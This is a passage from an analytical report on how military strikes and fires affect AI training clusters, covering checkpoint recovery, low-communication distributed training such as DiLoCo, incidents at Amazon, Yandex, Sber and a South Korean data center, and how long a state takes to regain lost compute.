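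| Surviving accelerators | Time left with current chips | Time left with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23 days | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 231 days | 579 days |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 16 years |

Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. The run in the example would be 60 percent complete if it were that size.

Losing the optimizer state adds hours to these times, while losing nine-tenths of the accelerators multiplies them by ten. A smaller cluster is interrupted less often. If each chip causes one interruption a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips stops about every five minutes and a cluster of 10,000 about every 53 minutes. Fewer interruptions improve the effective speed somewhat, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost chips.

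### Training across distant sites

After a strike, a state may still have many accelerators, but in separate data centers. Ordinary data parallelism can train a model across them only if the network between them is fast enough, because the sites must combine their gradients at every step. For the one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, each exchange is 2 TB and takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but a 90-day run of 450,000 steps allows only 17 seconds per step.

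One solution is a much faster network. Epoch AI planned one for 23 American sites with a combined power of 10 gigawatts, which would train a 72-trillion-parameter model using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The main difficulty is the amount of data, which requires 6 million gigabits per second between neighboring sites. Distance matters less, because light takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber connecting them. At that bandwidth, each exchange of data would take less than a quarter of a second, and the exchanges would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

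A state can't lay thousands of kilometers of fiber in the weeks after an attack, so this option depends on links built beforehand. Companies have commercial reasons to build them. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing the power and cooling available at single sites. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect regions, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

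The alternative is to exchange data less often. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains separately on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, H, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
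4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. The sites then begin the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.50, and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52. Subtracting these values from 0.50 gives −0.06 and −0.02, which average −0.04. Averaging the sites' weights would give 0.54. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses the direction of earlier rounds, so it may move the parameter past 0.54 if those rounds moved it the same way. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that each site keeps its own Adam averages between rounds. If one site is destroyed, the others therefore still have usable optimizer state.

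With H = 100, the sites in the earlier example would exchange data about every 29 minutes instead of every 17 seconds, and a 160-second delay would be tolerable. A run can also switch to DiLoCo partway. In the 2023 experiments, researchers trained a small model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then divided the work among eight groups of machines.

Estimates differ on how much DiLoCo reduces the model's quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from published experiments that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. At that rate, finishing the example run with 10,000 accelerators at eight sites would take about 347 days instead of 231. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats the quality of the combined update as the method's main weakness, but cites evidence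 that DiLoCo can match ordinary training with the same computation.

Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), lets sites train without waiting for one another and has shown almost no loss in quality. A central program running on ordinary processors collects updates from whichever groups of machines are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that drops out can later copy the current state from another group and rejoin.

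One paper simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. The cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful training when it was split into eight groups, compared with 58 percent when it ran as a single group that could drop failed slices. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions scored an average of 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 with ordinary training. The largest models in the paper had 9 billion parameters.

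*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training also continued after entire groups of machines dropped out, which resembles the effect of a strike more than scattered chip failures do.

The method also suits a state that has to combine old and new hardware. In ordinary training, the slowest chips hold up all the others. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team combined two generations of TPUs whose speeds differed by at least 18 percent and matched the quality of a run in which every group of chips waited for the slowest. The team also temporarily added machines during a run, raising the number of groups from 4 to 16. This cut total training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary data parallelism with the same extra machines.

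### How large distributed runs have become

Small companies that pool other people's accelerators have carried out the largest publicly documented training runs over the ordinary internet. The table's FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82.1% |
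| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not reported |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run with up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The machines trained separately for 20 minutes and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates, over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. This was possible because the software made the updates more than 146 times smaller. It sent only the largest changes, rounded them to 2 bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds.

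The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, it scored 80.6 against Llama 2's 84.3. These results show that the method can compete at equal model size, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the model is far from the frontier.

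Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI found a gap of the same size between earlier training runs over the internet and frontier runs. The computation used in the largest internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought the technical problems of training at frontier scale could probably be solved, but it doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips this decade.

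A state that runs its own data centers is in a better position than these companies. It doesn't have to recruit contributors or guard against dishonest ones, and its sites probably have connections of many gigabits per second. Its main constraint is the number of surviving chips. But nobody has publicly shown DiLoCo working on a trillion-parameter model, and trying it for the first time in the middle of a state's most important run would be a considerable risk.

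### Whether to resume, finish early or start again

A run that continues on much less hardware may finish too late for its model to be competitive. The example run ends 208 days later on 10,000 accelerators than on 100,000. If frontier training computation keeps growing 5-fold a year, rivals' largest runs will grow about 2.5-fold in that time, and a model that would have been among the best on its original completion date could be well behind.

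Better training methods may also make it cheaper to start again. Suppose a fraction f of the original run is complete, and a new recipe reaches the same quality with s times less computation. Resuming then takes less computation than starting again if

f > 1 − 1/s

The number of surviving accelerators doesn't affect the choice between resuming a run and starting over with a more efficient recipe, because having fewer slows both equally. A run that is 60 percent complete is worth resuming unless the new recipe is more than 2.5 times as efficient. The *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the open-source Marin project's first large mixture-of-experts model trained 3.6 times as fast as its earlier dense recipe, which used every parameter for every token. With a gain that large, a run is worth resuming only if it is more than 72 percent complete. Leading laboratories already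 use mixture-of-experts designs, so they are unlikely to gain as much from a single change.

The owner can also finish the model early. During most of a run, the learning rate is fairly high, which helps the model learn quickly but keeps its weights from settling. Lowering the rate to near zero over a short final phase, called annealing, clearly improves the model. Developers often use their best data in this phase. Covenant-72B's final phase used 14.2 billion tokens, 1.3 percent of the total. A quarter of them were ordinary web text, included to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned.

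If the example run had a planned total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a final phase of 1.3 percent would take 10,000 accelerators about a week, and a longer phase of 10 percent would take 58 days. With the shorter phase, the model would have been trained on a little over 60 percent of the planned computation. At 5-fold growth a year, the shortfall is equivalent to less than four months of growth in frontier training runs, and the owner could still improve the model with post-training. Finishing early is therefore usually better than waiting 231 days to complete the planned run, unless the strike came so early that the model is still weak.

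An owner who finishes a run early can still resume it later from the original checkpoint. The learning-rate schedule can also be changed during a run. When fewer contributors than expected took part in Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues extended the schedule by holding the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps, then continued lowering it as planned.

If the state expects to replace its cluster soon, it may have little reason to continue the run in the meantime. Suppose 100,000 new accelerators will be ready in 60 days. If the state waits for them, the run finishes on day 83. If it continues the run on 10,000 surviving accelerators until then, the run finishes on day 77, only six days earlier. The state could instead use the surviving accelerators during those 60 days to run or improve its finished models.

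## What data center strikes and fires have destroyed so far

In 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones disabled three Russian data centers, two of which housed supercomputers for training AI models. In 2025, a battery fire burned part of a South Korean government data center. None of these events destroyed a frontier training cluster, but they show what happens to stored data when a site burns and how quickly an AI company can restore its models after losing the use of its training machines.

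### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Several banks and payment companies in the region lost service, as did the ride-hailing app Careem. Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other parts of the world. Later that month, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again.

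Most customers recovered from copies stored elsewhere. In September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data that existed only at certain sites.

A customer could have several copies and still be exposed if they were all in the same cloud region. An Amazon region consists of several availability zones, each with one or more data centers and its own power supply. The UAE region has three zones, and the drones knocked out two of them. How this affected a customer depended on the type of storage:

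- A virtual server's disk exists in a single zone. If the zone burns, the disk's contents are gone unless the customer saved a snapshot, which Amazon stores separately.
- Amazon's standard S3 storage spreads each file over at least three zones and can withstand the loss of one. With two zones down, attempts to read or save files in the UAE region often failed.
- A copy in another region doesn't depend on the damaged zones at all, but customers have to set it up and pay for it.

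Amazon keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of each other. A signal covers that distance in about half a millisecond, so a database can write to two zones at once without slowing down much. The distance protects against a fire or a local power failure, but it offers little defense against a drone that can fly several hundred kilometers.

The design also relies on zones failing independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of being out of action at any given time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two are out together is 0.03 percent. If an enemy attacks all three and each attack has an even chance of succeeding, the chance of losing at least two is 50 percent.

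A laboratory that kept its checkpoints in S3 in one region would be following normal industry practice, but wartime attacks on that region could destroy every copy. Laws or contracts that forbid moving data abroad make this risk worse. A government that applies such a rule to model weights needs a second region within its borders, and in a country as small as the UAE, the same weapons can reach every possible site.

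### Yandex's services

Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine and develops two families of language models, YandexGPT and Alice AI. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers within a week in October 2026, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The science outlet T-invariant reported the locations of Yandex's three supercomputers in an article that Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

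| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Night of October 7–8 | Drones start a fire at Sasovo, the site of the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Night of October 8–9 | Drones damage part of the Kaluga site, Yandex's largest |
| Night of October 10–11 | Drones hit Vladimir, the site of the third supercomputer, Galushkin, and Yandex shuts the data center down |
| October 14 | YandexGPT is available to cloud customers again, and most functions of the Alice assistant return |
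| October 26 | Yandex says the supercomputers are undamaged and that it has moved them |
| November 10 | Yandex says it has restored 97.16 percent of cloud customers' data and can't restore the rest |

The first strike interrupted Yandex's cloud platform for AI models for less than a day. On October 9, the company said the platform had been working normally since October 8, according to Москва 24's *В "Яндексе" заявили о штатной работе облачной платформы для создания ИИ-решений* (2026). That same day, Yandex's consumer assistant, Alice, answered slowly and some of its functions were unavailable, as the business daily Kommersant reported in *В работе «Алисы» произошел сбой после атак на дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026).

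The cloud platform then failed again, probably because of the strike on Vladimir. *Yandex Cloud* (Карымова, 2026) lists YandexGPT 5 and 5.1, two Alice models, and three open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba among the services Yandex had restored by October 14, so this second outage lasted five days at most. The customer fine-tuning service was also back, which means Yandex had found hardware for some light training within a week of the first strike.

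Most of Alice's functions, including image generation and a mode for complex tasks, returned for consumers the same day. Calls through Yandex's smart speakers still didn't work, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс»: большинство устройств с Алисой AI снова доступны* (2026).

Yandex recovered this quickly partly because it had prepared. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said the company had moved its key systems to reserve sites that were ready in advance, and that his ministry had helped it find more (ServerNews, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках*, 2026).

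The remaining restrictions suggest that Yandex was short of servers. On October 14, customers still couldn't submit large batches of requests or use models on servers reserved for them, and one type of search request worked only between midnight and 6 a.m. Yandex also warned that it might limit customers who wanted more computing capacity, according to *«Яндекс» сообщил о восстановлении большинства корпоративных AI-сервисов* by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. Such restrictions would be expected if Yandex still had its model files but had fewer machines to run them on.

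### Whether Yandex's weights survived

Yandex hasn't said where it kept its weights or how many copies it had. The weights appear to have survived, because users could query its models again within days, far too little time to retrain them.

The restored DeepSeek and Alibaba models add nothing to this evidence, because Yandex could have downloaded their weights again. Yandex has also published a small version of YandexGPT 5, so those weights could be downloaded too. The best evidence comes from models whose weights are not public, such as YandexGPT 5.1.

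The reason the weights survived is less clear. Yandex may have had backups at another site, or its undamaged data centers may already have been serving the same models. The only copies may also have been at the damaged sites, on storage that the fires didn't reach, in which case a heavier attack could have destroyed them. The minister's description of reserve sites makes one of the first two explanations more likely, but he was speaking about key systems in general.

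The restored services don't show whether the weights of Yandex's newest model survived. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) reports that in September Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, an experimental mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion active parameters. Karymova doesn't list it among the restored models, but Yandex may never have offered it through that service, so its weights may well be safe.

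They also contain no information about unfinished training. If Yandex was in the middle of a training run on October 8, the public record doesn't show whether the optimizer state survived or how old the latest usable checkpoint was.

### The customer data Yandex lost

Yandex said it could not restore 2.84 percent of customer data because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on its platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza estimates from the company's 2025 results that the loss could be about 100,000 TB, roughly the size of 7,000 full training states of a one-trillion-parameter model.

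That estimate assumes the 2.84 percent is a share of everything stored in Yandex's cloud. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the loss smaller. Both the percentage and the explanation come from Yandex, which has an interest in blaming customers for not making backups. But the explanation fits Amazon's experience in the Gulf, where the data customers lost was also stored only at a damaged site.

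Yandex has since begun applying backup rules by default and opened new availability zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The default rules protect customers who would not have thought to set up backups themselves.

### Two accounts of the supercomputers

T-invariant interviewed four computing specialists, who were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They pointed mainly to the data centers' cooling systems, which draw in outside air, filter it and blow it through the server racks. During a fire, the same fans can carry soot onto circuit boards in halls that the flames never reach. Carbon conducts electricity, so soot between closely spaced contacts can cause short circuits, and other combustion products can corrode the metal. The specialists expected cleaning to take months.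 Replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

Yandex had started introducing liquid cooling in the summer of 2026. The specialists thought this would offer better protection in a fire but doubted that the company had finished converting all its sites.

The company said on October 26 that none of the three supercomputers had suffered damage and that it had moved them all out of their old locations. These were its first comments on the machines since the attacks began, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

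Neither account is conclusive. The specialists based theirs on how such buildings are cooled, but soot would have done little harm if the fans had stopped in time or the fire was in another part of the building. Yandex knows the condition of its machines, but it had customers and investors to reassure and withdrew its annual revenue forecast three days later. Moving the supercomputers suggests that Yandex considers them worth using, but some parts may still be damaged, and corrosion from soot can take time to cause failures. No independent inspection has been published, so the best test will be whether the machines return to normal work.

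By early December, Yandex had not announced that its supercomputers were training models again. The latest public status is from October 26, when Yandex was installing them at new sites and gave no completion date, according to *"Яндекс" перевез свои суперкомпьютеры на новые площадки* (Мамров, 2026). By then, the two machines from Sasovo had been out of use for 18 days, even if every chip is intact. A strike can therefore interrupt training for weeks just by making a building unusable.

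The company also said that the supercomputers are independent clusters and will go to different sites, as reported in Российская газета's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). Separating them does not slow training, because they never worked as one large machine, and it prevents a single strike from stopping all three.

Such a move would be much harder for a frontier laboratory. According to Yandex's 2021 figures, the three supercomputers contain about 3,800 Nvidia A100 accelerators, which fit in fewer than 500 servers and draw around 3 megawatts. Many data centers could accommodate that. A cluster of 100,000 current accelerators needs up to 175 megawatts, not counting cooling, and few buildings have that much spare power.

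The difference in computing power is just as large. In June 2026, Chervonenkis ranked 101st on the Top500 list of supercomputers, down from 19th in 2021. If all three machines could work together at 35 percent of their peak speed, they would take nearly 40 years to perform the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4. Yandex's quick recovery is therefore good evidence that a company can keep serving its models without its training machines, but it offers little evidence of how a laboratory would replace a frontier-size cluster.

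### The strike on Sber's unfinished data center

On October 14, Ukrainian drones struck a data center in Balakovo that belongs to Sber, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat models. Satellites detected fires there, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026). Sber confirmed the attack and said all its services were running normally.

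Some Russian commentators saw this as proof that Sber protects its data centers better than Yandex does, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL. A simpler explanation is that the data center was unfinished and not yet in service, so a strike wouldn't be expected to interrupt anything. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that construction was due to end in the first quarter of 2027 and that photos appear to show damage to the building.

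Sber's most advanced working supercomputer, Christofari Neo, is in Moscow, about 800 km from Balakovo, and nothing suggests that the company lost any model weights or training data. The Balakovo site was meant to be Sber's largest in Russia, with room for about 120,000 servers. Russian state media had reported that it would host the country's largest supercomputer from 2027. It is unclear whether the damage will delay the project.

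An unfinished site has some advantages as a target for an attacker who wants to limit a rival's future computing power. The owner has already spent money and secured a power supply there, and can't easily move either. But the accelerators, which are the most expensive equipment, may still be in a warehouse or on order, in which case the owner can install them somewhere else.

### The fire in South Korea

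On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving the building's backup batteries. The fire burned for about 22 hours and brought down 709 government systems. Restoring them all took about three months.

Most of the systems had backups, some of them at another site. The main exception was G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' work files. The government said G-Drive had no external backup because its storage was too large and slow. The fire destroyed all 858 TB. About 125,000 people used G-Drive, and the ministry responsible for government personnel was hit especially hard because its staff had to keep all their work files there.

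Size alone doesn't explain the missing copy. At the S3 price used earlier, storing another 858 TB would cost about $20,000 a month. Sending the data over a 10-gigabit line would take eight days, and then only new and changed files would need copying. G-Drive's slow disks may have made this harder, but a government could have afforded faster ones.

The accidental fire damaged one building but destroyed an entire storage system. The deliberate attack on Yandex hit three sites, yet the company recovered more than 97 percent of its customers' data. The amount of data lost depended more on whether each system had a copy out of the fire's reach than on how many buildings were damaged.

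Some South Korean officials could partly rebuild their files from email, copies on their own computers and documents they had filed in other government systems. A laboratory that loses its model weights cannot piece them together from such sources. It can replace them only by training the model again, even if it still has all its code, data and staff.

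## How much capability a state loses with its training clusters

A state that keeps its weights and its staff still loses whatever the destroyed accelerators were doing. Its AI capability has four parts, and a strike affects each differently.

| Part of capability | What it depends on | What a strike does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best existing model | The weights | Nothing, if a copy survives |
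| Number of instances | All the accelerators that can run the model | Cuts it in line with total compute |
| Pace of research | Researchers, and accelerators for their experiments | Slows it |
| Next generation of models | Research results, and a large cluster for months | Delays it |

Running existing models, doing research and training new models all use the same stock of accelerators, so a state can choose how to spread a loss among them. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for inference and 50 for research and training. A strike destroys 30 of the research and training units. If the state moves nothing, research and training compute falls by 60 percent. If it splits the remaining 70 units evenly, compute for each use falls by 30 percent. To the extent that accelerators are interchangeable, the loss depends much more on the share of the country's total compute that the attacker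 destroys than on which cluster it hits.

### How much compute a strike could destroy

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s worldwide, measured by 8-bit computing power. Between 12 and 16 million of these were running, depending on how long new chips take to install. If 16 million were running and the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 42 million will be running at the end of 2026. At the same national shares, about 30 million of them would be in the United States and 4 million in China.

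The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American.

| Site | Main user | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

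The top five sites together hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents, about 16 percent of the American total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its 99 tracked sites contain 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The top five account for 28 percent of the power at those sites, so by this estimate they would hold about 13 percent of the world's compute and 18 percent of America's, close to the first figure.

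An attacker who destroyed all five sites on the same day would therefore leave the United States with more than four-fifths of its AI compute. To destroy 60 percent, the attacker would have to eliminate 18 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all 99 tracked sites contain.

China has far less compute, but the one large Chinese site with a detailed estimate also holds only a small share of the country's total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 2 percent of the Chinese total. About eight sites of that size would make up 16 percent.

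An attack can destroy a much larger share of a company's compute than of its country's. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 550,000 of its roughly 615,000 H100-equivalents at two sites in Memphis. An attack on both sites could have destroyed about nine-tenths of the company's compute but only about 5 percent of the country's.

A country's companies may also own chips located abroad. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It says in *AI Chip Owners* that such companies often build data centers abroad, while most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. An attack limited to American territory would spare the overseas sites, which the United States could use if the host countries agreed.

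### How far inference fleets can take over training

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and a smaller part to the final training runs of its models, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. If OpenAI divided its research compute the same way in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of its total compute.

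That helps a laboratory that has to move its work to inference servers. Many experiments train small models and fit on a few servers, and reinforcement learning is mostly inference. A large pretraining run is the hardest to move. A state would have more places to put one if its companies had already linked several campuses for training, which Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes as a growing focus for the industry. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that the biggest sites can also run many jobs at once. A site that mostly serves users may therefore have training hardware too.

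Contracts can also keep a developer from moving compute to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says the developer may have no power to redirect that compute. This arrangement took up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's servers for OpenAI's models may have equaled up to 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. A company couldn't override these contracts in an emergency, although a government could.

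Taking accelerators away from customers also reduces a laboratory's revenue just when it needs to buy new ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and payments from customers cover much of that. Without government support, a laboratory could probably divert only part of its inference fleet for long.

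The largest reserve of replacement compute is outside the AI laboratories. The five best-equipped AI developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half of the compute running worldwide. Companies used much of the rest to select advertisements and posts for social media feeds, serve other cloud customers, or run models from smaller developers. A government willing to disrupt those businesses could replace much of the lost research compute within weeks or months, though it would still have trouble assembling a single very large cluster.

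### The delay in months

If a country's compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. A strike that destroys a fraction f of that compute leaves 1 − f of it. How long the country takes to regain what it lost depends on the supply of new chips after the strike.

- If supply shrinks in proportion, compute keeps doubling every T months from the lower starting point. It is back at the old level when (1 − f) × 2^(t/T) = 1, so t = T·log₂(1/(1 − f)).
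- If supply continues unharmed, the country receives the same number of new chips as it would have without the strike. It is back at the old level when 2^(t/T) − f = 1, so t = T·log₂(1 + f).

Nine months is a reasonable value for T. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles about every nine months. The total stock grows 2.6-fold a year and doubles every 8.7 months.

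| Share destroyed | Time to regain old level, supply shrinks | Time to regain old level, supply unharmed | Still behind after 18 months, supply unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (the five largest US sites) | 2.3 months | 1.9 months | 0.5 months |
| 30% | 4.6 months | 3.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 60% | 11.9 months | 6.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 90% | 29.9 months | 8.3 months | 3.3 months |

A state that regains its old level of compute is still behind where it would have been without a strike, and the last column shows by how many months. Without a strike, it would have four times its original compute after 18 months. If it loses 60 percent of its compute but its supply of new chips is unharmed, it has 3.4 times, a level it would otherwise have reached 2.1 months earlier. The lost chips matter less as the total grows. If supply also falls by 60 percent, the state stays 11.9 months behind.

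Both delays are proportional to the doubling time, T. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that world compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the delays for a 60 percent loss would shorten to 9.2 and 4.7 months. For a country whose compute doubles every 18 months, they would be 23.8 and 12.2 months.

For the United States, the assumption that chip supply is unharmed is fairly realistic as long as the fighting doesn't reach Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips. China's position is weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Smugglers might not be able to deliver much more at short notice. Huawei is also short of fast memory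 for its chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

New chips also need buildings and electricity. The formula for unharmed supply counts only chips that were coming anyway, so it requires no extra sites, but it assumes that the sites under construction for those chips survive and get power on schedule. If the attacker also hits unfinished data centers or the substations that feed them, the chips will sit in warehouses and the delay could exceed both estimates.

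A state that wanted to recover faster would have to buy more chips and house them. Even the fastest large projects take most of two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though a damaged site with a working grid connection could be ready sooner. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, rebuilding the five largest sites would cost about $168 billion, including $115 billion for servers and networks. The world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so a rich state could afford this, but it would have more difficulty getting chips ahead of other buyers.

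### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

A surviving model can do everything it did before the strike, but rival models keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 158 the following April, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. A state whose best model had stayed at GPT-5's level would have fallen 16 points behind in 13 months, or more than a point a month.

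How much this matters depends on the use. A model translates captured documents just as well after a rival builds a better one, but it becomes less useful for hacking, because defenders with newer models find and fix the flaws it would have exploited.

The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones shows how long a frozen model can stay ahead of anything others can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For example, Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

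Other estimates are mostly longer. In tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months. NDTV puts the institute's estimate for most of 2025 at six to ten months. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

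Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the lag on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar work. A reasonable range for the lag is four to ten months, so if a leading state could no longer improve its best model, anyone with enough accelerators could run an equally good open model within that time.

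### Open-weight models as a floor

The same lag limits how much capability a state can lose. If a leading state lost every copy of its own weights with the cluster, it could download the best open-weight model and would fall back four to ten months in quality. It could then switch to a better open-weight model whenever one appeared. A state whose own models are already worse than the best open-weight model would lose no quality.

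The fall would be larger for a laboratory whose best model has never been released, since the estimates compare only published models. A downloaded model also lacks the owner's fine-tuning.

More importantly, the floor that open-weight models provide rises only if developers keep releasing better ones. The strongest come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. A strike on China's data centers would leave existing downloads intact but could slow or stop new releases. The Chinese government could also forbid further releases during a conflict, and another government might refuse to use Chinese weights for fear of hidden behavior. Mistral's open models would then provide a floor, though probably a lower one.

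Open weights do nothing for the other three parts of capability, which all need accelerators.

### Whether AI researchers could make up for lost compute

A state with a strong surviving model might try to replace lost experiments with more thinking, by having thousands of instances plan studies, write code and analyze old results. Whether this would work depends on how easily research labor can substitute for research compute. Economists describe the relationship with a formula such as

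R = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, K is compute for experiments and L is labor, each relative to its level before the strike, and a is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits the pace however much labor there is.

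Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that compute and labor are substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

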